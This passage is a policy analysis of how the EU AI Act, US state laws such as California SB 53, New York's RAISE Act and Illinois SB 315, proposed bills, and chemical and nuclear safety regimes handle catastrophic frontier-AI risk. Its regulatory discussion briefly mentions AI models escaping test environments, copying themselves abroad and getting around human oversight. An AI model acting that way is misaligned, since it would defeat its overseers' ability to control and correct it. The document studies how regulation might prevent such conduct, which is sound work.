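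An earlier draft put the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a bill analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The exact number matters little for an epidemic. The words "single incident" matter more, because they separate the two hazards with equal expected deaths. Hazard A, which kills one person a year in separate accidents, never counts, while hazard B, which could kill a million people at once, counts if the risk is "material". SB 53 sets numbers for how severe a harm must be, but it doesn't define how likely a risk must be to count as material.

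SB 53 excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model", such as a library. A developer therefore can't defend an old model by pointing out that newer models give the same help. The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities seems to allow that defence.

### What the California law covers

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or have started to. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", those whose revenues also exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they release a new model.

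Chapter V of the AI Act covers Heron, the invented model trained with 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, but Heron is far below the compute threshold in California's SB 53. With the same 300 billion parameters, it would need about 56 trillion training tokens instead of 10 trillion to exceed that threshold. The largest version of the protein model ESM3 is below the threshold by a factor of more than 90, so a law made for catastrophic risk can miss specialised biological models, just as the AI Act does.

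California's law covers Osprey, the model that only builds its successor, much more easily than EU law does, because it applies whether or not an engineer in Dublin uses the model. If Osprey's developer used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train it, the company's framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

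California also protects employees who handle safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and update them monthly on the investigation.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Since amendments in March 2026, its definitions have matched California's almost word for word. The amended text published by the New York State Senate differs from California's law mainly in administration. A new office within the state's financial regulator can write further rules, and large developers pay its costs. The AI Office in Brussels, by contrast, has to wait for the EU budget before it can hire. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, a large developer must also file a statement about its ownership and contacts. This registers the developer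 but doesn't require it to show that the model is safe.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York dropped an earlier plan for outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor must know how to assess the safety of frontier models, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. These conditions are stricter than those a company normally faces when it chooses its own evaluators.

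The audit is narrow, however. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring an "independent audit of compliance" with the law's section on frameworks. The auditor can check that a company ran its tests honestly and followed its own rules. But if the company allows release at any score below 60% on a test of dangerous biology when the limit should have been 30%, the audit wouldn't reveal that the limit was too high.

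### A federal bill that goes further

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the outside checker to answer a harder question. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a federally licensed verifier. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis posted on an online forum, estimates that about five companies meet these thresholds.

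The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate and report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. Safeguards would be adequate if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The company therefore wouldn't make the final decision about how much danger is acceptable, which is an improvement on Chapter V and the state laws.

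The test still depends on a probability nobody knows. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $5 billion a year and might cause an epidemic that kills a million people. If the verifier values each life at $10 million, the yearly cost of the risk is:

- at a chance of one in a million: 1/1,000,000 × 1,000,000 × $10 million = $10 million
- at a chance of one in a thousand: 1/1,000 × 1,000,000 × $10 million = $10 billion

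The model passes easily on the lower estimate and fails on the higher one. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree by that much.

The bill's other main tool is the emergency order, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with the possibility of renewal. Someone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

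Such an order could stop Osprey, whereas the Commission might be unable to. By default, it would also cover later models trained in substantial part on Osprey's outputs. But if Osprey had only written the code to train its successor, the company could argue that the successor had learned from other data and so was not covered.

The bill isn't law. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November 2026, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The bill would replace much of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted.

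### Asking permission first

Under a licensing regime, a company must convince a public authority before it acts. The best-known early statement of this idea for AI is *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, several of whom worked at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It argues that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that capabilities spread quickly. It proposes safety standards, registration and reporting, and enforcement by a regulator, which could require a licence to deploy a frontier model widely and perhaps another to develop one.

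Soon afterwards, in September 2023, the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley took up the idea and proposed an independent body to license advanced AI. Their 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would instead require developers to take part in a federal testing programme before deployment. Congress has not passed either proposal.

The main objection is that a licence is only as good as the tests behind it. Suppose an authority reviews 20 models a year and one of them is too dangerous to release. Its tests catch a dangerous model 80% of the time and wrongly fail 10% of safe ones:

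- safe models blocked each year: 19 × 10% ≈ 2
- chance that the dangerous model gets a licence: 20%

The authority would delay about two harmless models a year and still let a dangerous one through about once every five years. That would be much better than having no check if the danger is an epidemic, but the delays would not be worth it if the danger is a scam that the company could stop the next day.

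This suggests requiring a licence for steps that nobody can reverse. Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example, because no authority can recall the copies. A licence matters less for a model behind an interface, since the company can switch it off, although switching it off doesn't help if someone has already learned from the model how to make a virus. A licence to release a model would be useless for Osprey, so the authority would have to license the training run or the internal use.

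Licensing also favours companies that have the money to wait for a licence. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator that depends on those companies for expertise may adopt their view of safety.

### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes regulating the companies that develop frontier AI instead of individual models. It suggests, as an example, that the rules could apply once a company spends $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Financial regulators already supervise banks as whole companies in this way, because a badly run bank can still make a sound loan.

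The approach fits loss of control well. Weak security, careless use of in-house agents and pressure to skip tests are problems with how a company operates, and they can cause harm through a model that is still in development. A spending trigger would also cover a large developer that got excellent results from little training compute, as DeepSeek did with R1. But a small team that did the same might spend too little to be covered, and so might the maker of a dangerous protein model.

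The American laws combine a model trigger with a company trigger, and they mostly measure the company by its revenue. Whether they apply therefore depends partly on what the company sells. Suppose a company raises $20 billion from investors, trains Osprey and sells nothing. It has no revenue, so California would require neither a framework nor summaries of internal risks. The federal bill has the same gap, because its upper tiers require both high spending and high revenue. Such a case is plausible, since Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would sell nothing before then. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger avoids the problem because it depends only on spending.

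### Chemical plants and the Seveso III Directive

In 1976 a chemical plant near Seveso in Italy released a cloud of dioxin over the surrounding towns. The EU law named after the town is now in its third version, Directive 2012/18/EU. It covers about 12,000 sites and applies whether or not their operators sell anything.

The trigger is the quantity of dangerous substances on a site. For chlorine, the basic duties begin at 10 tonnes and the stricter ones at 25. For ammonia, the limits are 50 and 200 tonnes. An operator can't escape by staying just below each limit, because the directive adds the fractions together. A site with 15 tonnes of chlorine and 100 tonnes of ammonia has:

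15/25 + 100/200 = 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1

The total is above 1, so the stricter duties apply. The operator must write a safety report showing that it has identified the possible major accidents and taken the necessary measures to prevent them. For a new site, the authority examines the report before operations start. Inspectors normally visit at least once a year, and the authority must forbid operation if the precautions are seriously deficient.

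Much of this would suit a frontier laboratory. The operator must be able to prove at any time that it has done what is necessary, so the authority doesn't have to wait for an accident. Authorities must also identify groups of neighbouring sites where one accident could set off another. Nobody clearly has the equivalent task for interacting AI agents. Member states report to the Commission any accident involving a death, as well as near misses of particular technical interest. In California, by contrast, loss of control is a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone or causes a full catastrophe.

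Frontier AI risks can't be managed by quantity and distance the way chemical risks can. Engineers know how much chlorine is dangerous and how far a cloud of it will drift, so they can plan evacuations and keep housing at a distance. Training compute is a much poorer guide to danger than tonnes of chlorine, and distance doesn't protect people from a contagious virus or an AI agent that has copied itself abroad.

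The directive also applies only to sites in the Union, while most frontier laboratories are in the United States and China. Product-safety law has an advantage here, because any company that wants European customers must obey it. A purpose-built EU law could keep that advantage by making inspection a condition of selling in the Union. Medicines law already does something similar, and inspectors from EU countries visit factories in India that make medicines for Europeans. The EU would still get its leverage from a company's need to sell in the Union, but the company's duties could begin before any sale. The law would not reach a company that sold nothing in the Union.

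### Nuclear plants and inspectors on site

The Euratom Treaty of 1957 created a separate community for nuclear energy, which now has the same member states as the EU. Its 2009 nuclear safety directive, strengthened in 2014 after the Fukushima accident, requires every member state to prohibit running a nuclear installation without a licence. The licence holder has the main responsibility for safety and can't delegate it. The holder must also reassess the installation's safety at least every ten years.

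Nuclear-safety law requires the regulator to be independent of any body that promotes nuclear energy. The AI Office would struggle to meet an equivalent requirement because it belongs to the Commission, which also promotes the use of AI. A purpose-built law could move supervision to a separate agency with its own budget, and this is probably the easiest part of the nuclear model to copy.

Nuclear risk assessment is harder to copy, because nobody could show that a frontier model met a target like the one recommended for new reactors. As with boilers, engineers can work out from a reactor's parts how often its core will suffer severe damage. An international advisory group recommends that new plants have less than one such event in 100,000 years of operation.

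Euratom also gives the Commission its own inspectors, who check that nobody diverts nuclear material from its declared use. Article 81 of the treaty gives them access "at all times" to places, data and the people who handle the material. They can weigh uranium to find out whether any is missing. Stealing a model's weights leaves the original file in place, so an AI inspector would have to check access records and computer use instead.

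In 2026 Hungary proposed putting EU safety teams inside AI laboratories. Such a team could deal with several problems that the AI Office can't solve from Brussels. It would know about Osprey before the successor went on sale, could see a failed escape that the company didn't consider reportable, and could ask engineers what happened while they still remembered.

Placing four people at each of ten laboratories would take 40 staff, more than the 36 in the entire unit that now evaluates models. The teams should rotate, because people who share an office with a company's engineers for years may become reluctant to accuse them. The team or its agency would also need the power to stop a test or a training run, since otherwise the team could only observe. Most of the laboratories are outside the Union, so Hungary's idea would also require the companies' consent, a rule making it a condition of market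 access, or an agreement with another government.

### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Trigger | Covers internal use? | Permission in advance? | What counts as a catastrophe | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter V of the AI Act | Placing on the market; stricter duties for frontier capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Disputed | No | "Systemic risk", without numbers | The AI Office, and evaluators the company chooses |
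| California SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need $500 million in revenue | Yes | No | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident | A state office reads reports; the Attorney General can sue |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Yes | No, but large developers must register | As in California | A new state office reads reports; the Attorney General can sue |
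| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Yes | No, but large developers must register | As in California | A private auditor every year from 2028; the Attorney General can sue |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Training above 10²⁶ operations; stricter duties by revenue and spending | Yes | No, but the government can suspend a model | Almost as in California | Licensed verifiers and the federal government |
| Licensing (proposal) | Potentially dangerous frontier capabilities | Only if development needs a licence | Yes | Severe risk to public safety, without numbers | A public authority |
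| Company-based regulation (proposal) | A company's spending on AI research | Yes | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| Seveso III | Quantity of dangerous substances on a site | Yes, since no sale is needed | The authority examines the safety report of a new high-risk site | Serious danger to health or the environment | Public inspectors |
| Euratom nuclear safety | Operating a nuclear installation | Yes, since no sale is needed | Yes | Accidents and large releases of radioactivity | An independent national regulator |

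All three state laws cover internal use and define catastrophe more clearly than Chapter V of the AI Act. None of them requires a company to get permission before releasing a model, so a law made for catastrophic risk can leave that decision to the company, as the AI Act does.

### Where the American laws are weaker than the AI Act

The penalties are tiny for companies of this size. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million under the AI Act. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. In New York it is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a dollar were worth a euro, it would take this many violations to reach €600 million:

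- California: 600 × 1 million = 600 million
- New York: 1 million + 200 × 3 million = 601 million, or 201 violations

New York's penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees, so staying off the register for a year would cost a company $365,000 plus those fees. The penalty clauses for safety violations in California and New York cover only large developers. A company with less than $500 million in revenue has to report a critical incident, but those clauses provide no fine if it doesn't.

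The difference in powers is more serious. The Commission can demand access to a model, test it, and order the provider to restrict or withdraw it. The California and New York laws contain no such powers. If a developer in California honestly published that a model was extremely dangerous, and its framework allowed the release, SB 53 would give the state no power to stop the release.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a shift from disclosure to independent verification. That is fair compared with California and New York, but the shift is smaller compared with the EU, where signatories of the Code must usually let outside evaluators test their models and the AI Office can run tests itself. The Illinois auditor sends its findings to the company, which may redact trade secrets and security details before passing the report to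 the state, whereas the AI Office gets a signatory's framework unredacted.

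## Whether to adapt the AI Act or seek a new law

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said on 9 October 2026 that the AI Act was adequate to deal with rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Five days later, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a summit in Dublin that "we're going to need some new AI safety laws and rules", according to The Straits Times' *AI worms, ‘major’ incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit*. His reported remarks weren't specific to the EU, but Europeans also disagree about whether new laws are needed.

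### The case for adapting the Act

The argument for keeping the Act and improving it has three premises:

1. The EU already has binding duties on catastrophic risk and an office that can enforce them.
2. The Commission can close most gaps with guidelines, delegated acts and a revised Code, and the Act's scheduled reviews can deal with the rest.
3. A new law would take years.

People who agree on little else accept the first premise. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP who helped lead the Parliament's work on the Omnibus, wants less regulation and calls the Act a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Three organisations that worry about catastrophes, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, also start from the Act. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, they ask the EU to use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market,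 and to check what companies declare, for example about the compute they used.

Some evidence suggests that the existing system can act quickly. The Act's scientific panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October and then contributed questions to the AI Office's November letters to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. A new authority would have needed much longer to appoint its experts. But on 23 November the panel was still discussing the scope of its first work on weapons and loss of control.

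The duties also apply only to models that the Act covers. Huijts, in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, reads the Act as generally excluding internal research models and testing before sale. If he is right, no binding duties apply to Osprey, the hypothetical model used only to build its successor.

The Commission can change its guidelines by itself, but they only interpret the Act. Qureshi and colleagues cite a paragraph in the guidelines stating that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. If the Commission wrote that Chapter V covers Osprey, the company could refuse to comply and challenge any fine in court. Guidelines can narrow the Act more easily than widen it, because a company they leave out is unlikely to challenge its exclusion in court.

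Delegated acts bind every provider, whereas a revised Code binds only the companies that sign it. However, the Commission can adopt delegated acts only where the Act allows it.

The AI Act's scheduled reviews are a slow way to change it. Under Article 112 of the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission must evaluate the AI Office's powers by August 2028 and the whole Act by August 2029. Each review produces a report, and changing the law still requires a proposal that the Parliament and the Council accept. The Commission can propose an amendment sooner, but a change that waits for the general review will probably not come before 2030.

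### Which repair needs which instrument

| Instrument | Who has to agree | Repairs it could make | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | The Commission | Drop the language test for general-purpose models; list the safeguards the AI Office may demand after an incident | Bind a court |
| Revised Code | The AI Office and each company that signs | Require the full Model Report before a company publishes weights; set a common capability at which no signatory releases a model | Bind companies that don't sign |
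| Delegated act | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | Add tests for dangerous capabilities; adjust the compute threshold | Change definitions, or cover specialised models |
| Amendment | The Parliament and the Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Cover in-house models, specialised biological models and dangerous models that others have overtaken; require reports of escapes; require approval before a company publishes weights | Take over national security from the member states |
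| Change to the EU treaties | Every member state | Give the Union power over military AI; add rights to the Charter | Bind other countries |

The Commission can therefore improve how it measures and supervises the models the Act covers, but only lawmakers can reliably change which models it covers. The AI Office needs only money to hire more staff, so that step requires none of these instruments.

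In November 2026 the Parliament passed a resolution, by 405 votes to 133, asking for both a change to the EU treaties and a separate international agreement. According to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*, the Parliament wants new Charter rights, such as protection of a person's likeness, and wants the agreement to be modelled on nuclear non-proliferation.

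Two German MEPs had made more specific proposals in a debate on 22 October (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Axel Voss, a conservative, wants international inspections like those for nuclear energy, with mandatory tests before AI systems enter the market. Sergey Lagodinsky wants a "strategic AI restraint treaty" that includes the United States and China. Either proposal could give inspectors access to laboratories in California, which the EU can't do by itself.

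### How long a new law would take

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could first enforce Chapter V in August 2026, more than five years later. At that speed, the Commission couldn't enforce a law proposed in January 2027 until April 2032.

The whole Act is a poor comparison for a law that covers only the most capable AI. The Parliament adopted its rules for foundation models in June 2023. The Commission could enforce their successor, Chapter V, a little over three years later, a year after its duties began to apply.

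The Omnibus was much faster, taking about eight months from proposal to entry into force. But lawmakers usually agree more easily to give companies more time than to impose new duties on them. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Commissioner Jozef Síkela told the Parliament in the October debate that there had been "a big reluctance by the Council", and that nobody had expected an agreement soon. A new law on catastrophic risk might therefore take three years or never pass.

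A new law would probably be delayed, but Chapter V would stay in force during the negotiations, so the delay is a reason to start early. The strongest practical argument against starting is that the AI Office's few experts might have to help draft the new law while enforcing the AI Act.

### What happened when lawmakers reopened the Act

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the EU to delay parts of the Act by two years, including the duties for general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. Four months later, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

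The European Parliament approved the Omnibus in June 2026. Its press release on the vote, *AI Act* (2026), says the changes maintain the Act's main provisions. The final law delayed the high-risk rules by 12 to 16 months, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says the law is more than a postponement because it also introduced new prohibitions and stronger enforcement tools. One of the prohibitions covers AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent.

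According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market before the new, later date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that starts selling a recruitment tool just before that date could therefore avoid the high-risk duties for years by leaving the design largely unchanged. Systems for public authorities have a separate rule.

Lawyers who advise companies and a critic who wanted a lighter law agree that the Omnibus changed little of substance. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* tells companies that their underlying obligations haven't changed. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates high-risk AI and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

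For catastrophic risk, the most important result is that lawmakers did not change Chapter V's start date or compute threshold, although the companies had asked for a delay there too. This is mildly reassuring, but an amendment to cover in-house models would still be riskier than the Omnibus was, because it would open Chapter V itself to negotiation, and opponents could demand a higher threshold or later deadlines in return.

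Leaving the Act alone doesn't fully protect it either. The Omnibus came from the Commission's own drive to simplify EU law and make companies more competitive, and the Commission could propose another at any time. The risk of losing existing duties is a good reason to keep an amendment short and to wait until it has enough support, but not to rule one out.

### The case for a new law

The argument for starting again also has three premises:

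1. The Act's duties depend on the wrong event, placing a model on the market.
2. Nobody has to approve a dangerous step before a company takes it.
3. A broad law divides attention and political support.

The incidents of 2026 support the first premise, because a law that applied from the start of training would remove the doubts Euronews raised about models that escape during a test.

A defender of the Act can reply that this requires adding one sentence to the Act, not passing a new law. Chapter V is already a separate regime inside a product law, so lawmakers could extend it to every model trained above the compute threshold, whether or not anyone sells it, without changing the rules for makers of toys and recruitment tools.

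This reply is convincing about the drafting but not about the EU's power to legislate, because the Act is mainly an internal-market law. In 2000 the EU's highest court annulled a directive on tobacco advertising because it did too little to improve how that market works. To regulate a model that nobody sells, lawmakers would have to show, for instance, that differing national rules would otherwise obstruct trade.

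A new law might face the same problem, but its drafters could look for another legal basis in the EU treaties. The Seveso III Directive on chemical plants, for example, rests on the EU's environmental powers, which extend to human health. Those powers might cover an engineered virus, but they are a less natural basis for a rule about AI agents.

Product law can require advance approval, even though Chapter V of the AI Act doesn't. The EU regulates cars as products, and a national authority has to approve each type of car before the manufacturer can sell it. Lawmakers could add a similar requirement to Chapter V. Writing a new law wouldn't guarantee one, since the American laws made for catastrophic AI risk don't require approval either. Advocates of approval would have to win the same political argument in both cases.

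The claim about divided attention is easier to support. The AI Board, which brings together the member states, reviewed recent developments in AI technology when it met on 18 November 2026. It also discussed industrial AI, self-driving vehicles, AI literacy and prohibited practices, according to Uuk. An authority responsible only for catastrophic risks could have spent the whole day on those risks.

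But a broad law also wins votes, because it can offer something to different groups. Parliament passed Chapter V as part of an Act that had something for rights campaigners, consumer groups and companies, and a law about catastrophes alone would need a majority without those trades. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir 2026), Uuk lists MEPs from different parties who see gaps in the law, including the Green Kim van Sparrentak, the Socialist Brando Benifei and the conservative Voss. However, Kokalari, who belongs to the same political group as Voss, told the Greens and Socialists in October that they lived on a different planet.

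In their accounts of that debate, Soares and Stanciuc don't mention anyone who wanted to replace Chapter V. The critics mostly wanted to add to it.

### Keeping the Act and adding a narrow law

In November 2026, the EU's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors and its ethics advisory group published a joint statement, Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They argue that traditional guard rails no longer suffice but warn against weakening existing legislation. They would let low-risk uses progress quickly and require stronger testing and safeguards for uses that are highly autonomous or hard to reverse. They don't call for a separate law, but a short one alongside the Act would fit their advice. It could have four provisions:

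- It applies to a company that trains a model above a compute threshold, or finds a listed dangerous capability in any model, whether or not the company sells it.
- The company needs permission before it publishes the weights of a model with such a capability.
- The company must report escapes from test environments, including failed attempts.
- The AI Office can order the company to stop a training run or in-house use.

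These provisions would cover Osprey and a dangerous protein model without changing the wording of Chapter V. No such proposal appears to be before the Parliament.

A law would also help companies that want to slow down together, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed. They wouldn't have to agree on a limit among themselves if the law set one. Huijts points out that such coordination might breach EU competition law if it restricts innovation or puts new competitors at a disadvantage, although he thinks carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be possible.

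The drawback of a narrow law is duplication. One escape could require two reports with different deadlines, and companies already complain about overlapping EU rules. The law could avoid most of this by using the same regulator and accepting the documents that companies prepare under the Code.

The list of dangerous capabilities would be harder to write, because a list that is too short will miss new dangers and one that is too long will cover university laboratories whose models pose no threat. Even so, a short law looks more promising than replacing Chapter V, because the existing duties would survive if the proposal failed.

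### Relying on liability

*Liability* means whoever causes harm has to pay the victims. It could replace some rules made in advance, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them.

Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) made this case in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act. They objected that the product-safety approach works backward from a vast range of possible harms, which makes the law very complex. They wanted liability to be the main instrument and proposed dividing it between an AI system's developers and its users, depending on where the harm comes from. To meet its responsibilities, a company would have to know what data went into its system and how to retrain it after a breach.

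This approach is attractive for frontier AI because a regulator wouldn't need to know how to make a model safe. The company knows its model best, and it would have to find the safeguards itself or pay for the damage.

Most politicians who now want liability rules see them as an addition to the Act. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, wants the Commission to bring back the withdrawn directive. Benifei argues that fines punish a company without compensating its victims, who may struggle to prove fault and causation when an AI system acts autonomously. Stanciuc also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

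Síkela answered that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already cover some of this. The revised directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, and victims don't have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault.

But a manufacturer can avoid liability under the directive by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. Gianmarco Gori, the legal researcher, told Soares that a manufacturer can argue a product left its control against its will, and asked whether it should be enough for an AI company to say it didn't want its AI to escape. The directive also compensates only people, so a company such as Hugging Face couldn't claim under it. Van Sparrentak's proposed liability act would suit such cases better because it would cover testing and development.

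A catastrophe exposes a more basic weakness, which an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing an epidemic that kills a million people, and a court would award €1 million for each death. The company has assets of €50 billion:

- harm from the epidemic: 1,000,000 × €1 million = €1 trillion
- expected harm per year: 1/1,000 × €1 trillion = €1 billion
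- the most the company can pay: €50 billion
- its expected cost per year: 1/1,000 × €50 billion = €50 million

A safeguard that costs €200 million a year and removes the danger would be an excellent investment for society, but the company would lose money on it because bankruptcy limits how much it can lose. The victims' families would also have to prove that the model had helped to make the virus, and the people who made the virus wouldn't volunteer the evidence.

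Lawmakers could require insurance, as they do for nuclear plants. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect laboratories and charge careless companies more. But no insurer could pay a €1 trillion claim, and none has reliable data for setting premiums.

Kretschmer and colleagues themselves name nuclear technology and human cloning as exceptions where societies impose rules in advance. A model that could help cause an epidemic seems closer to those exceptions than to ordinary software. Liability is much better suited to an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face, where the victim knew what had happened and the company could afford to pay. A law covering such incidents would also encourage companies to make their tests safer.

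### What another country should copy

Many EU politicians want other countries to follow the EU's example, and some already combine similar elements in their own laws. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, has both rules for high-impact uses and safety duties for systems trained with very large amounts of compute.

A country can copy Chapter V without the product-safety system, because Chapter V doesn't depend on it. In the EU, Chapter V is in operation and the AI Office has started work, while most of the high-risk rules are still postponed.

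Copying the whole AI Act makes sense for a country that also wants to regulate recruitment tools and medical AI, and already has standards bodies, testing bodies and inspectors. The EU had all of these and still couldn't get its standards ready on time. A country without them would spend years building a system that does little to reduce catastrophic risks.

Chapter V needs only a small expert office, but it also needs a large market behind it. Take again the company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion and a maximum fine of €600 million:

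| | Small country | The EU |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the company's sales | 1% | 20% |
| Annual sales there | €200 million | €4 billion |
| Maximum fine compared with those sales | Three years' worth | Less than two months' worth |

The company might leave the small country rather than risk the fine, but it would probably stay in the EU. If it left the small country, people there would lose the product and still be exposed to a virus or an escaped agent from abroad.

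A small country could instead ask for the frameworks and Model Reports that companies already give the AI Office. That would take the companies little extra work, and the country could also require them to report any incident that affects its networks. It could also join other countries in testing models.

A country that hosts a frontier laboratory has more power and responsibility because its inspectors can enter the building. It should copy the duties in Chapter V of the AI Act but start them earlier, so that they cover training and in-house use. It should also define catastrophic risk by the harm a model could do anywhere, rather than by the model's effect on a market or how it compares with the newest models.

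Two features of the Act outside Chapter V are worth copying. When the same company provides a model and an agent, the AI Office supervises both, according to Mondaq. The Act also requires that people be able to stop a high-risk system. A country that copied this requirement should extend it to any agent that can do serious damage, whatever its provider says the agent is for.
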